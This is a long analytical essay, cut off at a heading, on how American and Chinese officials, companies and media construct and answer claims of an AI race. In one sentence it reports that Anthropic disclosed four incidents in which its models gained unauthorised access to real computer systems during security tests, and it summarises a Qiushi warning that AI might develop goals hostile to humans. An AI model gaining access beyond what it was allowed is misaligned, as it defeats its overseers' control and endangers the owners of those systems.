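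It is also hard to tell how many separate opinions the Fudan papers express. One of this article's five authors is Wang Yibo, presumably the same Wang who wrote with Cai Cuihong about Trump's AI policy. That paper took its Manhattan comparison from another Fudan article, which may well be this one. If so, the paper on Trump's policy repeats this article's judgment instead of adding a separate one.

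Li makes a different mistake. Li's article says that Trump's order names no country but is clearly aimed at China, which is a fair inference if Li labels it as one. Two paragraphs later, Li writes that the order "acknowledged" that American science lags behind China's, which an order that names no country can hardly have done. Other Chinese writers could now quote Li's inference as an American admission.

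Neither text calls for a Chinese crash programme. If Li's view is common among Chinese security analysts, the Genesis Mission may have worried them less than its name suggests, since people who think a programme is badly designed have little reason to copy it.

### A call to slow down

The slowdown debate of September 2026 contains more actual replies. Much of the record comes from two *Global Times* articles. One is *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), and the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted the other as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Both rely largely on Reuters for what Americans said, so the newspaper's Chinese readers received Dario Amodei's argument through Reuters and then the *Global Times*.

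- 8–10 September: Axios reports that three researchers at Anthropic have warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The *Global Times* reports the Axios story. Documented citation.
- 12 September: Reuters reports that Amodei wants AI development to slow, but only as far as American companies can keep their lead over China.
- 12–13 September: China's minister of state security publishes an essay on the risks of AI. Coincidence in time.
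- 13 September: Trump, asked whether the industry should slow down, says that the United States is "leading China in AI" and that he wants to keep it that way. Documented reply to the debate, though not to Amodei by name.
- 14 September: Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, criticises "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Documented reply, according to the *Global Times*; the quoted words name nobody.
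- 22 September: House Speaker Mike Johnson says that the country can't have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. Reporter's inference, since the *Global Times* says only that his remarks "came after" Amodei's, though it is a safe one.
- 24 September: Chinese experts say that both American camps want to contain China. Documented citation.

A state-run Chinese news site carried the *Global Times* report under a headline about a "Doomsday Warning", and the translator David Cowhig translated it back into English in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). The Chinese version kept the important qualification that the researchers were not warning of an imminent high-level threat. But someone who found the English translation in a collection of Chinese texts might count it as evidence of Chinese concern about AI, when its only sources are three employees of an American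 company.

The minister's essay appeared in the journal of China's internet regulator on the same weekend as the argument over Amodei. Such an essay usually takes longer than a day or two to prepare, so it was probably not a reply. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what attackers can do. He didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China. The first of the six risks he listed was to China's political system, from rumours and hostile propaganda that AI makes cheap to produce.

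This is better evidence than most quotations in the race debate, because the models exist and anyone can test what similar ones do. It shows that a senior Chinese official takes American capabilities seriously, but not what he wants to do about them, since the same fear could justify building equivalent Chinese models or seeking limits on everyone's.

### What the foreign ministry rejected

BBC Mundo's headline, *China rechaza la idea de que está en una "competencia maliciosa"*, translates as "China rejects the idea that it is in a 'malicious competition'" with the United States over control of AI. But the article reports that China had warned against confrontation and malicious competition. Guo was complaining about how Americans compete and didn't deny that the two countries were competing, so a writer who relied on the headline would misrepresent him.

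The *Global Times* used Guo's words twice. On Monday 14 September, it reported that he had spoken "on Monday". The article that Sputnik reprinted ten days later also has him speaking "on Monday", in nearly identical sentences. Perhaps he repeated a prepared answer a week later, as spokespeople do, or perhaps the newspaper reused the old quotation. In either case, a researcher who counted both articles would be counting the same Chinese position twice.

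American journalists took the ministry's answer as a refusal, as in the headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. That reading is accurate but incomplete. The refusal supports an argument that the journalist Derek Thompson, in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), says he often hears from people in AI. They argue that America should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Thompson adds that many who make this argument begin by saying they aren't experts on China.

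The September exchange is weak evidence that China won't slow down. Amodei's proposal, as Reuters reported it, would have kept American companies ahead. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Any Chinese government would have rejected those terms, whether it was racing to AGI, indifferent to it or privately frightened of it, so an analyst can infer almost nothing about China's attitude from its answer. A proposal for equal, verifiable limits on both countries would be a much better test.

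### Slowing down as containment

Chinese experts had good reason to see containment in Amodei's proposal. Amodei tied the slowdown to keeping a lead over China and said that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Xin Qiang, of Fudan's Center for American Studies, made the case carefully to the *Global Times*, saying that Americans feared China would catch up faster if they slowed down, and that this fear was overriding concerns about safety. He also warned against using AI rules to "lock in" existing advantages. Xin had little need to infer American motives, because Trump and Johnson had said nearly as much about China that weekend.

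By 24 September the argument had become broader and weaker. The experts in the article Sputnik reprinted said that both the companies that wanted to slow down and the officials who refused were protecting American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, thought the talk of slowing down was a way to pressure China. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called it "a face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

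If both slowing down and speeding up prove that Americans want to contain China, no American policy could count as evidence against the claim. Michael Kuiken's assumption that China's best work is always "behind the curtain" is also impossible to disprove. The *Global Times* had also reported facts that fit the companies' stated reasons. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra reached its own threshold for critical cyber capability. Companies that only wanted to hold China back would have gained little by publishing this. Commercial and safety motives can coexist, and Amodei was open about wanting both safety and an American lead.

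According to Sputnik's reprint, Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for trade and economic cooperation, said that Americans expect a rival to treat them the way they would treat a rival. This explanation of how Americans read Chinese intentions deserves testing, but the experts quoted alongside Zhou also assumed the worst about a rival's motives.

The article then uses American institutions to show how close China has come. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models, and quotes JPMorgan on Chinese models that are free to download and cheaper to run. An American who wanted the US to speed up could use the same figures and add that Chinese state media accept them.

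### Chinese voices for going faster

At least one Chinese executive took the American warnings about AI's dangers as a sign that China was behind and might need to move faster. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kinds of risk that American companies were debating. He said that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

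This is the clearest case in either exchange of a Chinese speaker using an American statement as a reason to hurry. But Xu, like Eddie Wu of Alibaba, speaks for a company rather than the Chinese state. Huawei sells AI chips, so it benefits when model makers train more and larger models. Xu was also advising companies to catch up, not urging the country to reach AGI first.

A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote more gloomily in a personal blog post on 13 September. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently, and expected AI to match that work within six months or a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates Liu's explanation for carrying on anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu was thinking of "other companies", whose models would improve and end Liu's career even if DeepSeek's did not. Without that context, the quotation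 sounds like a Chinese admission that the AI race is under way.

Liu especially disliked the idea of Anthropic, an American company, controlling the most advanced AI. The post argues that the best models should be cheap and open to everyone, because otherwise a few companies would keep them for a tiny minority. In this debate, Anthropic is described as a company warning about AI, a company trying to contain China and, by Liu, as the reason to keep building. None of these descriptions came from the Chinese government.

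### Three summits

The September debate over slowing down took place between two meetings at which the governments agreed to talk about AI safety. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. That agreement came four months before Amodei's proposal, so the debate can't have produced the idea of a dialogue, though it may have made the subject more urgent.

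Xi arrived in Washington less than two weeks after Guo's criticism. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. China had rejected an American slowdown but was evidently still willing to discuss safety.

The two governments' accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differed in ways that matter to anyone quoting them. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi calls for the countries to guard against the risks of *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence) and keep it under human control, while Trump proposes more cooperation in farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence). The White House had said in September that both leaders agreed to use the new term,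 but in this report only Trump uses it. Because *chaoji zhineng* also has an older sense, superintelligence, a Chinese reader could think that Trump had suggested building it together.

U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xinhua's report doesn't mention this agreement and gives only Xi's general words about human control. Bessent may well be right, since official accounts of summits are short and what he described is consistent with what Xi said. But anyone who writes that China accepted this limit on military AI is so far relying on his television interview.

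Trump's position is hard to summarise from one quotation. On the day of the meeting he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a government can want safeguards between the two powers and few rules at home. A Chinese analyst could still cite the warning about regulation as evidence of American recklessness and the promise of guardrails as evidence of cooperation.

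Bessent also said in the interview that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Two months earlier, the Chinese minister had named American models as a danger to China. Nothing in AsiaOne's report suggests that Bessent knew of the minister's essay, so the resemblance appears to be a coincidence. Each official's remarks are still useful to the other, because they show a foreign official treating AI as a weapon.

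That same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent thought Chinese customers were ordering few of the chips they could still buy legally because China was trying to develop its own. He judged China to be "many years behind" in that effort.

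### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning about AI on the day the chip rules changed. There is no sign that either event caused the other. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the article said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. In English, the phrase usually means AI improving itself faster and faster, an idea the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965.

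The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is less definite. Some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which could be any sudden advance. The translation matters here, as it does for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. But the article states the threat to human survival separately, so that claim doesn't depend on how the phrase is translated.

Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment analyst, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. He is well placed to judge where such language appears, but its appearance there doesn't establish a change in policy. jacquesthibs notes that some people may read the article as the journal's own view, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down. jacquesthibs's essay also gives the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.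 For example, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

Two other *Qiushi* articles from 2026 would give American readers different impressions of Chinese thinking on AI. In May, Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research academy for information technology, wrote about the "competitive landscape" in AI and repeated Xi's view that speeding up AI development was a strategic question for China. In July, the journal published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping whose title translates as "Let technology always remain a human tool". The newsletter Sinocism published an English version translated by Anthropic's model Claude and edited by a person. Machine translation may gradually reduce the influence of a few intermediaries over what Americans read, though someone still has to choose the articles.

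An American looking for evidence that China is racing could quote Yu, while one looking for evidence that China could be a partner on safety could quote Wen Ping or the November article. All three pieces appeared in the same journal within about six months. They needn't contradict one another, since a government can want to develop AI quickly and also want to control it. American officials describe their own aims in roughly the same way.

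Most of the attention to the November article has gone to its warning, but a supporter of racing might notice that a leading Party journal had just treated it as possible that AI will one day accelerate its own development. The dominance doctrine depends on that belief. The article contains no goal, budget or deadline that would point to a Chinese sprint, but someone who already feared one could take it as a sign that Beijing had understood what the winner would gain.

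### Who turned first

Which side appears to be responding depends on where a writer starts the story. The Chinese science network looks like a reply if the story starts in November 2025, but not if it starts in 2023. Researchers can reduce this problem by looking for patterns across documents collected over many years.

CSET's *Mainframes* searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the American defence publication *Defense One* and the journal *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI as a competition, such as an "arms race", a "Sputnik moment" or a "battle for talent". It then sorted these descriptions by whether the speaker was explaining the world, urging people to change something, or criticising the comparison itself.

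The number of articles with language about an AI race grew over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. China's national plan came two years later, so it can't have been the origin of this language. Most of the articles used the language to explain events. The people who most often used it to demand action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad. The study includes no Chinese-language sources, so it can't show whether Americans or Chinese spoke of a race first. It also counts competition between companies, which may account for some of the early peak.

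*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) covers both countries and a much longer period. The researchers used Google's Gemini, a large language model, to classify more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each side described the other. The results form a daily record of hostility in both directions. American uncertainty about China's intentions declined steadily as more documents described China as a competitor or as a power that wanted to overturn the existing order. American language turned lastingly hostile in March 2018, and Chinese language did so fourteen months later, in May 2019.

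The researchers then tested what predicted harsher Chinese language about the United States. Earlier confrontational American statements did, but Chinese documents' descriptions of China in terms of national pride, capabilities or interests did not. If the result is right, what China says about America depends more on what America says about China than on how strong or proud China feels, as critics of the race story would expect.

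However, the result covers the whole rivalry, including Taiwan and trade, and AI is only a small part of that. Trade policy may also explain the dates. In March 2018 Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods, and in May 2019 trade talks broke down and the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology. Chinese officials may have been reacting to these events rather than to what American officials said. American statements would still have predicted the Chinese ones, because officials usually announce and defend such measures in harsh terms, but softer language about the same tariffs might have made little difference.

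Gemini's training data almost certainly includes many accounts of how relations collapsed in 2018 and 2019, so in this study it might classify an ambiguous document from those years as more hostile than a reader at the time would have. It may also treat stock phrases in official Chinese differently from blunt American speech. Researchers could check for both problems by hiding the dates and having people who read both languages classify a sample.

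Even perfect classification would measure only what the governments published. Chinese leaders control official language much more tightly than American leaders do, and can keep it mild for years while their opinion of the United States hardens. When they allow harsher words after an American provocation, the change looks like a reaction, though the decision behind it may predate the provocation. The finding that American statements predict Chinese ones also doesn't rule out that Chinese statements influence Americans.

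In AI, the order of events was more complicated. China's July 2017 plan came eight months before the American turn, but it followed AlphaGo's victories and the White House's 2016 reports.

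## Companies and media that carry the claims

American technology companies have supplied many of the claims about China that officials and journalists repeat. "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the industry has used the idea of a race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu based much of Transformer's article on that paper. She uses newspaper advertisements, testimony, essays, policy submissions and campaign spending from 2017 to 2026 to compare what companies and investors said about China with what they wanted from the government at the time.

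Her examples show that warnings about China and requests to the government often arrived together. They are weaker evidence of what the warnings achieved, because she doesn't count the times companies lobbied without mentioning China, or mentioned it and lost. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had already found in 2019 that the loudest talk of an AI arms race came from technology companies and the American defence establishment. CSET's count of news articles from 2012 to 2019 was consistent with that finding.

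The early claims were mostly about competition and hardly about AGI. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. He told them that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that his notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies".

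Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Whether Wang was right depends on which spending he counted. Abiri cites 2024 private investment of $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, which puts the United States ahead by almost twelve to one. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

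### A Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017

According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer summarises, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017, well before most others made claims about AGI specifically. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

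The State Council's AI plan of that year was far from a crash programme for AGI. Altman may still have believed what he said, perhaps because of a rumour, and the verdict comes from one unnamed official. The pitch seems to have failed, since the large sums came from Microsoft, starting in 2019. Intelligence officials could compare his claim with their own information about China, which most people who hear such claims can't do.

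Altman, who wanted the money, described the Chinese programme himself. As with Jacob Helberg's remark to Reuters, the claim did not rely on a shortened or mistranslated Chinese speech.

### Thirty mentions of China

By March 2025 OpenAI was making the argument in public. According to Transformer, its submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal. The company gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright restrictions on training data. It also objected to state-level regulation, saying a "patchwork" of rules could undermine American leadership.

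The submission describes "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", which is the target date in China's 2017 plan. "Us" could mean the United States or OpenAI, and the company gains from the ambiguity because Congress has more reason to help America beat China than to help OpenAI beat Google. Amadori and colleagues quote a critic who says the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

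Some of the requests do relate to China. If Chinese developers can train on copyrighted books without paying and American ones can't, the Americans are at a disadvantage. But a company that needs text and electricity would ask for both regardless of what China was doing, so the submission is very weak evidence about Chinese plans.

Other companies used similar language to argue for both less state oversight and more federal testing. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported strengthening "America's dominance" and asked for faster government adoption of AI, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly.

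The Action Plan of July 2025 matched several of OpenAI's requests, including faster construction and discouragement of state rules. OpenAI may have been telling the administration what it already thought rather than persuading it, since Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and declared dominance his aim in January, two months before the company made its submission.

### From California to the Senate

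California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written in an essay against safety regulation that Chinese dominance was AI's "single greatest risk".

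Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The warning about China may have helped create the opposition he faced, but his explanation doesn't show that it persuaded him.

The argument failed a year later, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House had passed in May 2025. Supporters had defended the ban as necessary to avoid losing to China. Samm Sacks, the New America fellow, told Transformer that it was "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything would get it done. The Senate vote suggests she was exaggerating, though supporters of such a ban kept trying. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the race with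 China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

### Trading regulation for speed

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the bargain behind these campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove in the meantime. Abiri doesn't dispute that there is a race. He accepts it for the sake of argument and asks whether giving up regulation would help to win, which requires three assumptions:

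1. A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly close.
2. Rules slow companies down enough to matter.
3. Being first brings more security than hasty, lightly governed development takes away.

He cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index against the first. On a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Methods spread through open publication, researchers changing jobs, and falling costs.

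These figures are useful but dated, and they probably understate the difference between the models. Users may not notice a gap in ability when their questions are easy, and scores on an old test cluster near the top. People who expect an abrupt jump to AGI would also object that small leads in the past don't predict the size of a lead at the decisive moment. Abiri's evidence is most persuasive to people who expect gradual progress. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, a country that regulates can copy one too, so it risks little by moving slightly more slowly.

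He argues, on the second assumption, that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty about liability. He compares AI with the car industry, where he thinks environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The comparison supports well-designed rules in general rather than any particular bill. His answer to the third assumption is that unregulated development makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, including America's enemies, and later makes it harder to keep AGI under human control. If both countries accept the bargain, each faces the dangers that the other has stopped regulating, which explains the article's title.

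### For and against selling chips

Companies have also used the race to defend opposite chip policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter export controls and has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. *Echoes of Power* (2025), a study of political bias in ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers, repeats his case for controls as an example of Western companies' concerns.

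Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Two think tanks made related arguments about the rest of the world. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blames poorly explained controls for pushing other countries away from American suppliers. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* stresses that American chip companies make about three-quarters of their sales abroad.

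Amodei and Sacks have different races in mind. Amodei is thinking of the dominance claim, under which a few months' delay in China could decide the outcome. Sacks is thinking of a contest for customers, in which refusing a sale means losing a customer. Saying only that the United States must beat China therefore gives an official no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

Each company's view also suits its business. New export controls cut Nvidia's expected sales by about $8 billion in one quarter of 2025. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese models. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the turn toward exports partly to American technology companies reaching the limit of what they could earn under the controls.

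In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced either. Their reading is plausible, because a president who thought China might soon use such chips to gain permanent dominance would be unlikely to allow the sales. The restrictions of November 2026 moved in the opposite direction, so American policy has followed both arguments within a year.

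### Paid messengers

Since 2025 people in the industry have also paid others to spread the message. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a fund for election campaigns. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that an affiliate of the fund ran for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The advertisement praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", but didn't mention AI or the sponsors' interest in how Congress regulates the industry.

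Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, an offshoot of the fund, would campaign for federal instead of state regulation. A year later, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money for posts on X promoting articles favourable to the AI industry, including defences of chip sales to China. Most of the posts didn't disclose a sponsor. One said it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, but this doesn't establish that the group paid for the posts about chips. Radauskas's *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (2026) reported that some of the campaigns attacked Anthropic.

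Chinese state media had already used Build American AI's campaign to accuse the United States of propaganda. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retells an investigation that the American journalist Taylor Lorenz published in *Wired* in May. According to People's Daily Online, the group offered influencers about $5,000 a video to tell Americans that China was trying to beat them in AI and might take their jobs and their children's data. The article then connects the videos to the American intelligence agencies' threat assessment, a House hearing on Chinese robots and a government evaluation of DeepSeek, and concludes that "the United States" has built a complete chain of propaganda.

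The evidence for the chain is that the influencers' scripts resembled official language. People's Daily Online names no official involved in the videos, and the donors it lists are private investors and executives. It attributed a lobbying group's actions to a country, much as NBC's headline attributed Alibaba's to China. Twelve days later, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online used the same investigation in an article that called the Chinese AI threat a rehash of older "China threat" talk. Readers could then cite the Chinese press in two languages for one American reporter's findings.

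American lobbyists make the reverse accusation. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, the head of the American Edge Project said that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign against American data centres and that Sanders was "walking right into it".

### Chinese firms and their reasons

Chinese companies have some of the same incentives. A chipmaker benefits when customers fear losing access to Nvidia, and a laboratory that depends on state money benefits when officials think China is behind. Zhu Songchun's call to give AGI the status of China's nuclear programme and Eric Xu's advice to model makers to speed up both fit this pattern.

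But there is much less evidence that Chinese companies lobby with claims about an American race to AGI. Abiri notes that policymaking in Beijing is opaque, so scholars have to infer motives from speeches and from changes between drafts of rules. If Alibaba had sent the State Council a submission like OpenAI's, outsiders would probably never have seen it.

More is known about what the companies did. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), which uses data from 2017 and 2018, reports that the main Chinese technology companies sped up work on their own AI chips after the United States temporarily banned sales to the telecommunications company ZTE and moved against Huawei. They were already working within Made in China 2025, a state industrial policy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links the later chip controls to a shift toward openly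 published models, though both governments had favoured open-source AI before the controls tightened. Both studies describe companies responding to American restrictions, not to American statements about AGI.

Self-reliance is probably a better pitch in Beijing than a race to AGI, because the leadership has already made it policy. A Chinese company also has reasons to avoid presenting itself as the state's champion in such a race, since that could attract American sanctions and frighten foreign customers. Its public silence about the race therefore doesn't reliably show what its executives tell officials.

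Abiri thinks Beijing nevertheless makes a version of the American bargain. When Chinese regulators finalized their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the draft's requirement for blanket advance licensing but kept political content rules and security assessments. This supports his view that they wanted to avoid slowing the industry. He also makes the stronger claim that Party leaders present AI as a "zero-sum contest for national survival", but the statements he quotes are milder. In April 2025 Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", which could equally justify caution or haste.

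### DeepSeek as a broken blockade

Chinese state media presented a private company's work as a national victory. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares what American officials, Xinhua's website and users of two discussion sites, Reddit and China's Zhihu, wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1 appeared. Much of the argument concerned the H800, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful so it could sell it in China under American export controls.

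The House Select Committee on China saw DeepSeek's use of these chips as proof that the controls leaked. Articles on Xinhua's site said the company had broken a "technology blockade" and destroyed the "illusion" that chip controls could hold China back. Engineers on Zhihu were pleased too, but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. People on Reddit mostly discussed Nvidia's share price.

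The state media account has some basis, since DeepSeek did build a strong model under restrictions, but it omits that the company used American chips. It also makes a project with several causes look like one country's reply to the other, as did the headlines that presented China's science network as an answer to Trump.

Liu and Widder argue that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. The H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made because of American rules, fits this argument well. A Chinese company succeeded with it, and American officials used that success to argue for stricter rules. But Liu and Widder go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the commentary is not describing an existing race. They studied what people wrote about DeepSeek, which doesn't show whether the Chinese government is racing.

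### Motives on every side

Pointing out a company's interest in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Nvidia would defend chip sales whether or not they helped the United States, so its defence is weak evidence either way and doesn't settle what China is doing. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the American debate as a scramble in which all parties "manufacture risk narratives" to gain power over the industry. Even if every party does this, the models could still be dangerous.

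Some Americans clearly believe in the race. Amadori and colleagues quote an Axios report that senior Biden officials were "unusually blunt in private" about wanting to keep China from winning in AI. Someone using China only as a slogan would be more likely to stress it in public, though these officials were still talking to reporters, so their remarks weren't fully private. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American concern in 2021 and 2022 was at first about anyone misusing advanced AI, and then narrowed to China as an authoritarian state that might reach AGI first. That sounds more like a worry that developed over time than a sales pitch.

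A person can also believe a claim and profit from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China. He then started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. His investments suggest that he sincerely expected demand for computing power to grow, but they would pay off even if China had no interest in AGI. Others have no obvious product to sell. David Feith, for example, also writes that America must win the race, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and mentions chip smuggling as a current problem.

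The critics also have prior commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" in a 2025 paper, before he co-wrote "When the Chips Are Down". Rendall and colleagues cite both papers and quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Because the two papers share an author, they shouldn't count as independent findings.

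Hashim, another of the paper's authors, edits Transformer, which published Liu's article. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, and it has reason to welcome an attack on the industry's favourite argument against safety rules. But it also funded CSET and RAND, which Liu lists among the organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's China policy, so she was willing to criticise her funder's other projects. Readers can check OpenAI's submission themselves, but Altman's conversation with the intelligence officials is much harder to check because the public knows of it only through what people told *The New Yorker*.

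## Whether China is racing to AGI

The race claim could be true even though American companies profit from making it. Testing it means looking at what Chinese officials and executives have ordered, funded and built. By December 2026 the Chinese government had not publicly set a deadline for AGI, put anybody in charge of reaching it, or concentrated money and chips on it. Several Chinese companies do want AGI, and at least one now has billions of dollars to spend on it.

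### What the state has planned

The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council released in August 2025, is the most detailed account of what the Chinese government wants from AI. According to Transformer, it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its targets are for how widely AI is used. The Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) reports that the State Council wants AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

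Americans have already exaggerated these targets. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article from the week of Xi's visit to Washington, gives the goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy by 2030". But the 90 percent refers to devices and software agents, and a phone with a built-in assistant might well count toward it.

According to CSET's summary, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) also covers research on various approaches to AI and a larger supply of data, computing power and talent. Like the chip spending that the USCC cited, these would serve ordinary industry as well as an AGI programme.

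The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, in a phrase about exploring development paths. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, five times as many as in the previous one, and notes that it has a full chapter on computing power. Trivium China thinks the word "explore" suggests Beijing isn't yet convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route to more general AI. Officials may also be reluctant to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

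The plan uses more urgent language about technological self-reliance than about *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It calls for "extraordinary measures" on self-reliance and gives the subject its own section. The same officials approved both passages, so the contrast is good evidence of their priorities, however the Chinese term is translated.

The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* also concludes that the plan puts wide deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, thinks Beijing nevertheless sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and expects planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces. These views are compatible, because a government can think AI matters more than any other technology without trying to build AGI.

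### Where the chips are

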